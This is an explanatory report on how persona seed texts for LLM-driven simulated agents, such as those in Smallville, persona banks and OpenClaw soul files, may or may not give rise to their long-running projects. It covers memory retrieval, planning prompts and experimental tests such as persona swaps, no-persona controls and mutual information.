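# Persona seed descriptions as the source of simulated agents' long-running projects

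## What are a persona seed description and a long-running project?

A persona seed description, or seed text, is a short text that gives a character in a computer simulation its identity, occupation and acquaintances before the simulation starts. A language model then produces everything the character says and does. Some characters take on a long-running project, which means they work for days on one thing, such as a research paper or a musical composition. The seed text is the first place to look for the source of that project, because everything else about the character comes later.

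### Language models, prompts and simulated agents

A language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue any text it is given, which is called the prompt. The model builds its continuation piece by piece and normally picks each piece at random from the likely candidates, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The content of the prompt affects how likely each answer is. If the prompt asks only what a man does at nine in the morning, the answer might involve almost any job, but if it first says that he runs a pharmacy, the answer will very probably be that he opens the shop.

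The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, expresses this as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. When a chatbot appears to remember an earlier remark, the software around the model has added that remark to the new prompt without showing the user. Likewise, a simulated pharmacist stays a pharmacist only while a program keeps putting that fact, or things that follow from it, into the prompt.

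That program, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, turns the model into a simulated agent, which is a character whose words and actions come from a language model and who usually has a stored memory. The harness runs in a loop, in which it describes the character and its present situation to the model, receives an action in reply, carries it out in the simulated world and records what happened. In many designs, the records form a memory stream, a dated list of the agent's observations, plans and conclusions, and the harness includes a selection from that list in later prompts. A run is one complete simulation from a given starting point.

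### John Lin's paragraph

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known simulation of this kind, Smallville, which is in the style of the video game The Sims. Its 25 agents live in a small town with houses, shops, a café, a bar, a park and a college. They wake up, cook breakfast, go to work and stop to chat. At each step the model, a 2023 version of ChatGPT, writes a sentence about what the agent is doing, and the program turns it into movement on the map. Verbs such as "want" and "decide" are shorthand when applied to these agents. Park and colleagues compare them to animated Disney characters and say their behavior does not imply genuine agency.

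The researchers wrote one paragraph for each agent. A program split the paragraph at its semicolons and entered the pieces as the agent's first memories. The paragraph for John Lin yields ten pieces, and most of his characterization is in the first. It gives his occupation (he runs the pharmacy at the Willow Market), his disposition (he loves to help people) and a standing concern (he is always looking for ways to make it easier for his customers to get their medication).

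The other nine pieces are about relationships. John lives with his wife Mei, a college professor, and their son Eddy, who studies music theory, and he loves his family. He has known the old couple next door, Sam and Jennifer Moore, for a few years, and thinks Sam is kind. The text is quite specific about how well he knows people. He knows one neighbor well, and knows of two others whom he has never met. Tom Moreno is a colleague and friend, and the two like to discuss local politics.

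The occupation makes it likely that John will be behind a counter on a weekday morning, and the relationships make some conversations more likely than others. The standing concern differs from both because it involves something John would have to bring about, and because it has no natural end. Of everything in the paragraph, it seems most likely to lead to a long piece of work. But it is only a sentence, and in the morning that Park and colleagues describe in detail, John washes, eats breakfast, checks the news, talks with his son and his wife, and opens the pharmacy counter by nine. The account doesn't show him trying to make medication easier to get.

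### Other kinds of seed text

By 2026 the hand-written paragraph was one option among several. Researchers who need many agents often use a persona bank, a large collection of ready-made persona texts. The first release of NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* (2025) held 600,000 persona texts, six for each of 100,000 invented Americans. A few months later, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) raised the number of personas to 6 million, with more than 560 occupations. A statistical model first draws traits such as age, place and occupation so that the collection matches US census figures. Language models then write a personal narrative around those traits.

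One field in the first release covers career goals and ambitions, so an entry in a persona bank can include aims. A language model generated those aims as plausible for someone with the persona's job and town, which complicates any later claim that an agent's aim came "from the persona" and not from a model.

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) drew fifty agents from the Nemotron persona collection and gave them no task. The agents could post publicly, send private messages, join group workspaces or do nothing. Each agent's persona text was a fixed system prompt, an instruction that precedes everything else the model receives, but the agent wrote its own memory as it went along. For comparison, the researchers tried other persona collections, including Twin-2K-500, which is based on survey answers from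 about 2,000 real people. They measured who kept in touch with whom and how agents answered personality tests, but did not count projects.

A third kind of seed text is a form with a field for goals. Wang, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Behavioral Alignment of Language Agents in High-Stakes Crowd Simulations*, simulated 80 civilians in a school during a shooting. A language model drafted their profiles, which have separate fields for name, age, gender, occupation, personality, emotional disposition, motivations and goals, communication style, knowledge and backstory. One of the civilians is Robert Chen, a 45-year-old mathematics teacher and former engineer whose goal is to help students develop logical thinking. The form makes his goal easy to find, but the goal had little chance to become a project because the simulation is about an emergency. The sample log printed for one student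 runs from second 2 to second 52. Wang and colleagues measured whether people ran, hid, froze or fought.

The newest kind belongs to agents that act on live platforms. OpenClaw, software for running agents that stay active for long periods, keeps the persona in a file named SOUL.md, the soul file, and inserts it into the system prompt when a session starts. Many such agents post on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum whose members are AI agents. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) print the default soul file and four others they wrote for an experiment. The default opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It then recommends having opinions, working things out before asking, and respecting the user's privacy.

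These files say less about a character's life than John Lin's paragraph does. They contain core beliefs, limits on conduct, a tone of voice and a preferred rhythm of posting. Oracle is told to speak rarely, in flat statements, and never to ask a question. Contrarian is told to seek out threads where everyone agrees. Neither character has a job, a family or a neighbor. A soul file can therefore give an agent an aim for how to behave in conversation without saying what, if anything, it will spend its weeks on. Wilson and colleagues chose measurements that fit this kind of text. They measured the length of posts, the share of questions, phrases of disagreement and hedging, and the number of communities an agent joined.

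"Persona" covers texts with quite different contents, so a finding about one kind may not apply to another. For example, an experiment might show that a soul file changes the length of an agent's posts. That is evidence about style, but much weaker evidence about whether a paragraph like John's would lead an agent to start a month of work.

### Projects, routines and single tasks

In this report, a project is an aim that recurs over several simulated days or sessions and organizes many smaller actions. John's son Eddy, who is writing a piece of music for a college class, shows how an aim can organize smaller actions. He talks about the piece with his father before leaving the house. His plan for one Wednesday sets aside one to five o'clock for it, beginning with brainstorming and ending with polishing. When his father finds him strolling in the garden, Eddy explains that the walks clear his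 head and give him inspiration for the piece. The walks serve the same aim as the scheduled hours of work, though an observer who saw only a walk would have taken it for leisure.

John may open the pharmacy every day, but this is a routine rather than a project, because each opening repeats the last and brings nothing closer to completion. Buying food has a purpose and an end point, but one trip to the shop finishes it, so it is a single task. The same trip could be a step in a project if the food were for a party that an agent had been preparing since the day before. Identifying a project therefore requires knowing what the actions are for and whether that purpose recurs, which a list of actions alone does not show.

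Live platforms have no simulated days, so sessions take their place. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, a timer woke each agent about every twenty minutes, for roughly 400 sessions in a week. That is ample time for an aim to recur, but also for routines to accumulate and look like commitment. All the agents shared an instruction file that required them, in every session, to check their notifications, read the newest posts, comment on three of them and upvote what they liked. An agent that comments on three posts in each of 400 sessions is following a checklist. It would have a project if, for example, its comments kept returning to one unsolved problem and built on what it had written before.

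The length of a simulation limits how much of a project can be observed. The main Smallville simulation covered two game days, barely long enough to call any activity recurrent. Its projects are better understood as beginnings, or as work that the agents' plans describe as already under way.

### Stated, implied and unimplied aims

An aim can relate to a seed text in three ways. A stated aim is written in the text, like John's wish to make medication easier to get. A stated aim becomes a project only if the agent keeps acting on it.

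An implied aim is not stated in the seed text, but people who read that text would predict it more often than people who read other seed texts. Suppose, as an invented example, that John spent several days canvassing for Sam Moore, who is running for mayor. John's paragraph doesn't mention an election, but in it he discusses local politics with Tom and thinks well of Sam. Someone who had read it would therefore be more likely to predict the canvassing than someone who had read about a student preparing for a chemistry test.

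An unimplied aim is one that the seed text neither states nor makes more predictable. For example, nothing in John's paragraph would help a reader predict that he would start cataloguing the birds in Johnson Park. An unimplied aim can also be ordinary. Readers might expect almost any character to take up regular exercise eventually. That aim would count as unimplied for John because readers would expect it just as readily from another character's paragraph.

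These definitions concern whether an aim can be predicted from the persona, and a predictable aim may have another cause. In Smallville, for example, a user can address an agent as its "inner voice", which makes the agent more likely to treat the message as an order. When a user told John in this way that he would run against Sam in the election, John decided to run and told his wife and son. The aim came from a message the user typed during the simulation. Yet readers of John's paragraph, which mentions local politics, might well predict a candidacy more often than readers of most other paragraphs, though perhaps not one against a neighbor he likes. The aim could then count as implied under the definition above. Showing that an aim came from the persona and not from somewhere else therefore takes an experiment.

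### Where a lasting aim could come from

The question, then, is whether a lasting aim comes from the seed text or from the model, the setting, other agents or chance.

The language model is a plausible source of agents' long-running projects because tendencies from its training can affect every character it generates. All 25 agents in Smallville used the same model. If agents with quite different seed descriptions all tended toward organizing community events, the descriptions would be a poor explanation for those projects.

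The setting includes the places and tools the simulation offers and any instructions outside the persona text. Smallville has a college and a café but no harbor, so agents there are unlikely to take up sailing. The Moltbook checklist is also part of the setting. It produces behavior that recurs for a week in agents whose soul files never mention it.

Other agents can pass an aim along. In Smallville, Sam tells Tom at the grocery store that he is running for mayor. Tom later discusses Sam's chances with John, who has already heard the news from someone else, and soon much of the town is talking about it. If John had gone on to work for the campaign, conversation would have given him the opportunity, but his inclination to take it would have come from his seed description. Many real cases are probably mixed in this way, so it makes more sense to ask how much each source contributed than to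 look for a single one.

The remaining possibility is chance. The model picks its words partly at random, so a small difference on the first morning can lead an agent into a different conversation and change the rest of its week. Alisch and colleagues ran their world of fifty agents ten times with identical personas, memories, platforms and schedules, so the runs differed only through random sampling and the timing that followed from it. If an aim appeared in only one of those runs, the seed text alone could not explain it, because all ten runs used the same text. The Smallville stories come from a single run, so nobody can make that comparison for John.

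## How does the seed text reach an agent's daily plans?

The seed text can affect a day's plan only if the prompt for that plan contains the seed's words or something derived from them. In Smallville, the program splits John Lin's paragraph into separate memories, selects some of them, condenses those into a short description of John, and puts the description at the top of the planning prompt. A phrase can be lost at any of these stages, and Park and colleagues published enough of their prompts to show where.

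### The memory stream

The ten pieces of John's paragraph are the first entries in his memory stream. Each entry is a sentence or two of plain English, stored with the times when the program created it and last retrieved it. As John goes about his day, the program adds entries for what he does and what he sees other people and objects doing. The published design doesn't mark the seed entries as special, so the sentence about making medication easier to get goes into the same list as an observation that the refrigerator is empty.

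The program shows the model only part of the list. In 2023 the whole list would not have fitted into ChatGPT's prompt, and Park and colleagues warn that so much material can also distract the model. In their example, Isabella Rodriguez, who runs the café, is asked what she is passionate about these days. The model gave a bland answer about collaborations, cleanliness and organization when it worked from a summary of all her experiences, but with a selection of relevant memories it had her talk about making people feel welcome and planning events such as a Valentine's Day party. An agent's stated aims therefore depend partly on which memories the program selects. Current models accept much longer prompts, so a few days of memories might now fit, but they could still distract the model.

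### How retrieval scores a memory

Retrieval starts from a query, such as a question about the agent or a description of the present situation. The program gives every memory a score for that query:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1, so the score is a plain sum.

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. That gives about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week.

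The model rates each memory's importance once, from 1 to 10, when the memory enters the stream. Brushing teeth is an example of a 1, and a break-up or college acceptance is an example of a 10. The scale measures poignancy, so a fact that is central to someone's life but undramatic, such as running a pharmacy, may well get a modest rating.

Relevance is how close a memory is in meaning to the query. A language model converts the memory and the query into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent meaning. The program then computes their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the lists point in nearly the same direction.

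These quantities have different ranges, so the program rescales each of them to run from 0 to 1:

scaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose it is eight o'clock on John's second morning and the query is "John Lin's core characteristics". To keep the arithmetic short, his stream holds only three memories. The first is the seed entry about his pharmacy and customers, which the program last retrieved 24 hours ago. The second is that he ate breakfast an hour ago. The third is an idea he had 12 hours ago for delivering medicine to customers who cannot leave home. The breakfast, the idea and all the ratings are invented.

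| Memory | Recency, raw → scaled | Importance, raw → scaled | Relevance, raw → scaled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the pharmacy, wants medication to be easier to get | 0.887 → 0.00 | 5 → 0.67 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Ate breakfast | 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.30 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Had the idea of delivering medicine | 0.942 → 0.51 | 7 → 1.00 | 0.70 → 0.80 | 2.31 |

The new delivery idea ranks above the seed entry. But if another query had retrieved the seed entry a moment earlier, the entry's raw recency would be 1. The delivery idea would then be the memory that had gone longest without retrieval, and it would get 0 for recency. The order would reverse, with 2.67 for the seed entry, 1.80 for the idea and 0.91 for breakfast. With only three memories this would hardly matter, because the program includes as many of the top-ranked memories as fit in the prompt. With hundreds of memories,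 these scores determine which ones the program leaves out.

The example also shows that a memory's score can fall further than the figure of 0.995 suggests. Rescaling turns a raw value of 0.89 into 0 if no other memory has gone longer without retrieval. If a week has passed and the stream contains a memory the program has not retrieved since the start, the lowest raw value is 0.43, and a memory last retrieved a day ago gets about 0.80 after rescaling. A day without retrieval therefore lowers a seed memory's score most at the beginning of a run.

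### The summary description

The short text at the top of an agent's prompts is its summary description. According to the appendix to Park and colleagues' paper, the program inserts the agent's name, age and traits directly. It then runs three retrievals, on the agent's core characteristics, current daily occupation and feeling about recent progress in life, and the model condenses the results of each into a sentence or two.

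Condensing can also remove details. The memories retrieved for Eddy's core characteristics included his studies in music theory and composition and his work on a new composition. The model's summary mentioned his studies but left out the new composition, which still reached his planning prompt through another part of the description.

The program rebuilds the description at regular intervals and reuses the stored copy in between. Each rebuild retrieves memories, which resets their recency. If the program retrieves John's seed entry about the pharmacy every morning, the entry's raw recency stays at about 0.89 or higher however long the simulation lasts. Without those retrievals, it would fall to 0.43 after a week and 0.19 after two.

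Other parts of John's seed text are used less regularly. It mentions two neighbors he has never met, Tamara Taylor and Carmen Ortiz, but the three queries are unlikely to retrieve that entry, so it may go unused for weeks. When an agent notices someone, however, the program runs a query about the relationship between the two. If John meets one of these neighbors for the first time, the entry's high relevance to that query can outweigh its low recency.

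The reset helps whatever the program retrieved last, whether or not it came from the seed text. If the delivery idea gets into John's description one morning, it has the same advantage the next morning. An idea selected early therefore tends to be selected again, which can keep a seeded aim in place or establish a new one.

### Eddy Lin's planning prompt

At the start of a day, the program asks the model for a plan. In the Stanford lecture *Architecting Generative Agents*, Park (2024) reduces the planning prompt to two parts, the agent's summary description and current status. The published example, for John's son Eddy on a Wednesday, contains the following, in this order:

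| Part of the prompt | Content for Eddy |
|---|---|
| Name, age and traits | Eddy Lin, 19; friendly, outgoing, hospitable |
| Core characteristics | Studies music theory and composition at Oak Hill College; loves to explore musical styles and to expand his knowledge |
| Current occupation | Is working on a composition project for a college class; is taking classes to learn more music theory |
| Feeling about recent progress | Is excited about the new composition but wants to spend more hours a day on it |
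| Previous day | A numbered outline of Tuesday, from his morning routine at seven to getting ready for bed around ten |
| Start of the answer | Wednesday's date and the beginning of a numbered plan, which the model has to complete |

The appendix confirms where the core characteristics come from. The labels for the next two rows are inferred from the order of the queries, but the sentences fit those labels well.

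The model continued the list. Eddy would get up and finish his morning routine at eight, go to classes from ten, work on his composition from one to five, have dinner at half past five, and finish his school assignments and go to bed by eleven. The program then broke the afternoon down into smaller steps.

The four hours that Eddy, a simulated student, spends composing are much less surprising to someone who has read the prompt than to someone who saw only the behavior. The prompt mentions the project twice and adds that Eddy wants more time for it. The model contributed a schedule, including the choice of the afternoon and the length of the session. The aim of composing was already in that morning's prompt, so the plan is no evidence that the model came up with it.

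However, the prompt alone doesn't show that the aim came from Eddy's seed text, because by Wednesday the summary description could also draw on memories from earlier in the simulation. Finding out whether the composition was there from the beginning requires reading the seed text itself, which the section on Smallville's projects covers.

The same description also begins the prompts for decisions later in the day. When John sees his son Eddy walking in the garden, the model receives John's description, the time, what John saw and a summary of what he knows about Eddy, then decides whether John should react. If he should, the program rewrites his plan from that moment on. The description also begins the prompts that generate conversation and choose where an activity takes place. It can therefore bring an agent back to a project, or give him a reason to interrupt it, at many points in the day.

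### How planned work supports the next plan

Park and colleagues introduced plans because agents that chose what to do one moment at a time had absurd days. Given only his background and the time, Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, would have lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one. With a plan, he has lunch once and then works on his research paper in the library. The program stores each plan in the memory stream with a place, a starting time and a duration. One of Klaus's plans is to read and take notes for the paper at his dormitory desk for three hours, starting at nine in the morning.

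Once stored, a plan is a memory like any other, and the program can retrieve it for the next decision. Carrying out the plan adds more memories, because an agent's observations include its own actions. After an afternoon of composing, Eddy's memories can therefore include the plan to compose, a series of entries in which he composes, and perhaps a conversation about it. When the program next searches his memories for his current daily occupation, all of these are relevant and recent. The model may then describe him as working on a composition, and the next plan will probably include more of it. The planning prompt also includes an outline of the previous day, so some of the influence does not depend on retrieval scores.

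Other agents can add to the loop. John has a memory that his son Eddy is working on a composition, so he asks how it is going when he sees him in the garden. The program records the question as an event for Eddy. One line about a project in one agent's seed text could thus produce entries in a whole family's streams.

Because of this loop, a project's persistence in Smallville is weak evidence about its origin. On the first morning, a seeded aim depends on the seed text. A few days later, most of the memory entries that mention it may be records of the agent working on it, and deleting the original sentence might change little. The loop would also sustain an aim that began with a chance conversation on the second day.

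The loop can also break when retrieval misses a relevant memory. After the two-day simulation, Park and colleagues asked Tom Moreno, John's coworker, about Isabella's Valentine's Day party. He was not sure there was a party, but he remembered that he had to discuss the election with her there if it was happening. The program had retrieved his plan to discuss the election but not his memory of hearing about the party. A longer project could fail in the same way if the program retrieved a step but not its purpose.

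Park and colleagues measured what stored plans contribute, but only to interview answers. They asked 100 people to rank answers by how believable they were, and converted the rankings into ratings like those used for chess players. The full design scored 29.89. Removing the general conclusions that agents draw from their experience lowered the rating to 26.88, and removing plans as well lowered it to 25.64. Agents without access to any memories scored 21.21. Stored plans seem to make an agent more convincing, but all versions were tested on the same two days, which the agents had spent with the full design, so the comparison cannot show whether Eddy would have stopped composing without stored plans.

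### Persona fields in the public code

In the code that Park and colleagues released, the seed text seems to reach the daily plans by a shorter route than the one in their paper. According to a published walk-through of the code, each agent's memory stream is in a folder called associative memory, while basic information about the persona is in its own file, scratch.json. The program loads the two separately.

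*Hands-on LLM-based Agents*, a tutorial by Hu, Ren and colleagues (2025), shows the fields for Isabella, the café owner in the simulation by Park and colleagues, along with a planning prompt for Valentine's Day and the resulting plan. The prompt includes the fields directly, so they do not have to be retrieved. Most of the plan is easy to match to a field.

| Field | Isabella's entry | Where it appears in the plan |
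|---|---|---|
| Innate traits | Friendly, outgoing, hospitable | No entry of its own |
| Learned background | Owns Hobbs Cafe and loves to make people feel welcome | Opens the café at eight and greets early customers |
| Current activity | Is excited that the day of the party has come and confident that it will succeed | Reviews the last details at seven in the morning; reflects on the party's success at eleven at night |
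| Lifestyle | Goes to bed around eleven and gets up around six | Gets up at six |

Eddy's planning prompt lists the same three innate traits that Isabella has. Eddy spends the afternoon composing and Isabella is organizing a party, so those traits cannot explain the difference. Occupation and current activity are much better candidates. Personality adjectives may still affect how an agent goes about a project, such as whether Isabella invites strangers, but a study that varied only these adjectives would be testing a part of the persona that contains little information about what to work on.

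The current-activity field matters most for projects, and it probably changes overnight. Isabella's entry opens with "Today is the day!", which would have been wrong the day before, when she was still decorating the café. Someone could have edited the text by hand for a tutorial, but the code also suggests a daily update. At every step, Park and colleagues' code compares the date with the one it stored last. It passes the planning function one label on the first day of a simulation and a different label on every later new day. According to a comment in the code, the agent's long-term plan is set up at the start of a new day. Since the program distinguishes the first morning from later ones, it most likely starts from the designer's text on the first and revises the current activity on the others.

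If so, the field contains the designer's seed text only on the first day, when an aim in it is a stated aim. From the second day on, it contains a model's account of what the agent is now doing, which may preserve the original aim, adapt it or drop it. Anyone who finds a project in the file at the end of a run would have to compare it with the file from the start to tell whether the designer wrote it.

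### Fixed, mixed and evolving persona texts

In the design that the paper describes, the seed text's influence can fade, and Park and colleagues expected this. They call the first memories starting points and write that the agent's summary and behavior will evolve as more records fill the stream. The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how fast it fills. The program draws general conclusions whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. No event can rate above 10, so an agent must have taken in at least thirty events a day, and probably a hundred or more, because most events are mundane and rate low. John's ten seed entries would be a small minority by the first evening. Frequent retrieval can keep a few of them in use, but the design does not guarantee that any will be.

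Other designs guarantee that the persona text reaches the model every time by putting it in the system prompt, as Alisch and colleagues did for their fifty agents and as OpenClaw does with its soul files. The model may still give a paragraph of persona less weight when pages of recent events follow it.

Some designs mix the two approaches. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building language-model software, has its own version of Park and colleagues' Smallville agent. One field holds permanent traits, and another, called status, holds traits that the user does not want to change. The program also writes a summary from the agent's memories and renews it every hour. In an example from the JavaScript version, Tommie is 25, anxious, talkative and fond of design, and his status is that he is looking for a job. Before he has any memories, his summary gives his name, age and traits, and then states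 that he has no specific core characteristics. The example then adds memories of a childhood dog, a tiring drive and a new home, which later summaries can draw on. Because the status field is meant to stay the same, his job search will remain there even after he finds work, unless someone edits it.

At the other extreme, a program can rewrite the persona itself. In *PHASE-Tree* (2026), a system for playing characters from television shows over long periods, a model receives a character's persona and recent experiences and determines whether any field needs to change. Under its instructions, a specific recent event can be enough to update facts such as occupation, relationships or hobbies, but core traits are harder to change. The new version can completely replace the seed text. The fields most likely to lead to a project, such as occupation and hobbies, are among the easiest to change, so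 a character could keep its original personality but lose the part of the seed text that made a particular project likely.

The design therefore affects how much one can infer from an agent's long-lasting aim. Eddy tells his father that his composition is due this week. If a fixed persona text mentioned the piece, every prompt a month later would still describe him as working on it, and he might keep composing simply because the program kept supplying the same sentence. In the paper's design, within a month he could hand the piece in, his summary could come to draw mostly on newer memories, and he could start another project.

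## How can one tell whether a project came from the persona?

Suppose that John Lin, the Smallville pharmacist, spent a week organizing home deliveries of medicine. The project would fit his seed text very well, and anyone could judge that after a single run. But a good fit does not show that the persona caused the project, because that depends on what would have happened with a different persona. If an agent described as a musician would have set up the same deliveries while living in John's house, John's persona explains little.

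To test whether a project came from the persona, researchers can rerun the simulation unchanged, with the personas swapped or randomized, and with the persona removed. They can also ask judges who don't know which persona each agent had to match projects to seed texts. All of these tests need a fixed rule for what counts as a project, such as work on a garden on at least three simulated days, and someone who doesn't know the personas should apply it to the logs. Otherwise, the person reading the logs might count an hour of watering as the start of a project if the agent is a botanist, but as a chore if it is a bookkeeper.

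### Repeating the run unchanged

Repeating a run from the same starting point, as Alisch and colleagues did with their fifty agents, can show whether a project appears nearly every time or arose by chance in one run. But because the persona, setting and model are the same in every run, repetition can't show which of them a recurring project comes from.

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that most relied on a single run, which it compares to drawing general conclusions from one case. By contrast, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran its simulated technology forum 30 times, for 30 simulated days each, to put a margin of error on its results.

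Even ten runs leave a wide margin of error. If a project appears in eight of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate is about 49 to 94 percent.

Repeated runs are scarce partly because of their cost. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that, at June 2025 prices, a run with 100 agents and 100,000 model calls costs $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a more capable one. Twenty such runs would cost between $100 and $2,000. But they assume only 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, per prompt, and a planning prompt like Eddy Lin's is several times longer, so runs with such prompts would cost more.

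### Swapping or randomizing the personas

In a persona swap, the researcher gives one agent another's persona text without changing its memory or surroundings. If the agent then takes up the other's project, the text is a likely cause. A program can also assign personas to agents at random over many runs. In an ordinary simulation, a gardener's persona might come with a house beside the park and friends who like plants. Random assignment breaks that connection, so the house and the friends can no longer explain why one persona gardens more than another.

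In an invented example, a program gives an agent persona A in ten runs and persona B in ten others, in random order. The agent takes up a garden project in 8 of the 10 runs with persona A and in 2 of the 10 with persona B. Randomly shuffling the persona labels among the twenty runs would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, only about 2 percent of the time, so the persona text probably caused the difference.

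Even if changing the persona text changes the project, it is harder to tell which part of the text was responsible. Replacing "pharmacist" with "musician" may also lead the model to assume a different income, daily schedule and circle of friends. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) describes this as a general problem with simulated people: changing one detail of a prompt can change others that the researcher meant to hold constant. Specifying those details helps, but the model may then give them too much weight because the prompt mentions them. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) also warns that models reconstruct the whole scenario around a change. A swap therefore tests the persona text together with everything the model infers from it.

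The layout of a persona description can also affect how an agent behaves. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Every version of the persona described the same strategic player who wants the highest payoff. With GPT-5.2 and 30 runs per version, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was a bulleted list than when it was plain prose. The gap was about as large in Claude Haiku 4.5, but 36 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 point in DeepSeek V3.2.

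Moves in a short game differ greatly from a week of gardening, but the result is a good reason to write each persona in several formats before comparing A with B. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) sets a standard that covers both problems: a simulation's outcome should respond to the right causal changes and stay the same under irrelevant changes to the prompt.

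### Measuring the connection in bits

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For personas and projects, the formula is:

I(S; G) = Σ p(s, g) × log₂ [p(s, g) / (p(s) × p(g))]

S is the persona, G is whether the garden project appears, and s and g are particular values of each, such as persona A and "yes". The term p(s, g) is the share of all runs with that combination, p(s) is the share with that persona, and p(g) is the share with that outcome. The product p(s)p(g) is the share the combination would have if persona and project were unrelated. The logarithm is positive when the combination is more common than that and negative when it is rarer. Σ adds up the logarithms for all combinations, each weighted by how often the combination occurs.

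For the invented example, the calculation is:

| Combination | Share of runs | Share if unrelated | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A, garden | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.271 |
| Persona A, no garden | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.132 |
| Persona B, garden | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.132 |
| Persona B, no garden | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.271 |

The total is about 0.28 bits. The garden project appears in half of the twenty runs, so before the persona is known, its presence is as uncertain as a fair coin toss, which is one bit. Knowing the persona removes 0.28 bits of that uncertainty and leaves 0.72.

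Now suppose that both personas lead to the project in 9 of 10 runs. Every combination is then as common as it would be if persona and project were unrelated, so each logarithm and the total are zero. Knowing which persona the agent had would not help to predict the project, even though gardening might suit both personas and someone who read either log might feel sure that the persona was behind the choice.

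Small samples tend to make estimates of mutual information too high, as Riedl (2025) notes in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, which uses the measure to study groups of agents. With one run of each of two personas, the formula gives a full bit whenever one agent gardens and the other doesn't. If the persona made no difference and every agent had an even chance of gardening, that would still happen half the time. Riedl compares his figures with values from shuffled data, and a study of projects could do the same by shuffling the persona labels.

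### Removing the persona

The personas may have had an effect even if the result is zero bits, because comparing A with B cannot detect an effect they share. A no-persona control, with the same model and setting but no persona text, can detect it. The invented results below show how this control changes the interpretation.

| Garden projects in 10 runs: A | B | No persona | Bits between A and B | Likely interpretation |
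|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.28 | Persona A encourages gardening |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 0.28 | Persona B discourages it |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | The model and setting are enough |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | Something that both texts share encourages it |

In the second row, an agent with persona A might be a keen botanist whose garden fits her perfectly, but the model would have produced the same project without that persona.

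Riedl used such a control in a guessing game. In each group, ten GPT-4.1 agents proposed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. He ran 200 groups without personas and 200 with them. Without personas, the differences between agents came from random noise and drift. With personas, agents developed stable individual tendencies. Some consistently guessed lower numbers, according to the summary in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026). The experiment shows that persona texts can create differences that last through a game, but not that they can give rise to projects.

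Without a persona description, many chat models act as a helpful assistant by default. That character isn't neutral and may have its own favorite activities. Adding a condition in which the agent has only a name would help separate the effect of having any identity from the effect of having a particular one.

### Asking blind judges to match projects to seed texts

One way to test this is to give a judge a description of a project, without names or job titles, and have the judge choose the seed text it came from out of, say, five. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. A higher score shows that the project contains information about the persona. If the researcher assigned the personas at random, the score is also evidence that the persona influenced the project. But if each persona came with its own house, friends and memories, the judge may be picking up on those, and the score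 shows only that the project fits the persona.

Matching can find effects that counting misses. If agents with personas A and B both make gardens in 9 of 10 runs, but those with A grow medicinal herbs and those with B grow flowers for a café, judges could match each garden to its persona. The persona would then have influenced the kind of garden, though not whether the agent made one.

Making judges choose among seed texts matters because almost any single match is easy to justify. A gardening project, for example, could fit a botanist's professional interest, a bookkeeper's need to relax after work, or a politician's wish to meet voters. In their review, Larooij and Törnberg found that 15 of the 35 studies relied only on subjective judgments, often of whether behavior seemed believable. An earlier version of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*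 (2025), points out that there is usually no correct answer to what an invented person would do. Choosing among five texts avoids this problem because the researcher knows which text the agent had. Judges could also write down their predictions from the seed text before the run, so that they can't fit their reading of it to the project.

Language models are cheap to use as judges, but they tend to rate their own output too highly. They may also share the associations that produced the project, such as linking retired teachers with community gardens. They could therefore match projects to personas well even where human readers would not see the connection.

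The agents' own explanations are no more reliable. In Riedl's game, one agent justified starting near the middle of the range by its experience with "corraling cattle". That is a sensible first guess whatever the agent's background, so the persona may have influenced only the explanation.

### The model, the setting and the instructions

Even a careful comparison can mislead if something outside the persona limits what agents do. For example, agents with different personas may end up with similar projects because they all use the same model. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), researchers gave language models 50 personas with the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of human participants. The models still did significantly worse than people when the goal was to give a different answer from their partner's. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), a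 review of 21 studies, found that most checked whether the models' average behavior matched people's, while fewer checked how much it varied. In the studies that checked variation, the models' behavior usually varied less than people's.

A persona that has little effect in one model may have more in another, and the only way to find out is to compare personas in several models. A project that appears under every persona in one model but not in other models probably comes from that model rather than from the persona.

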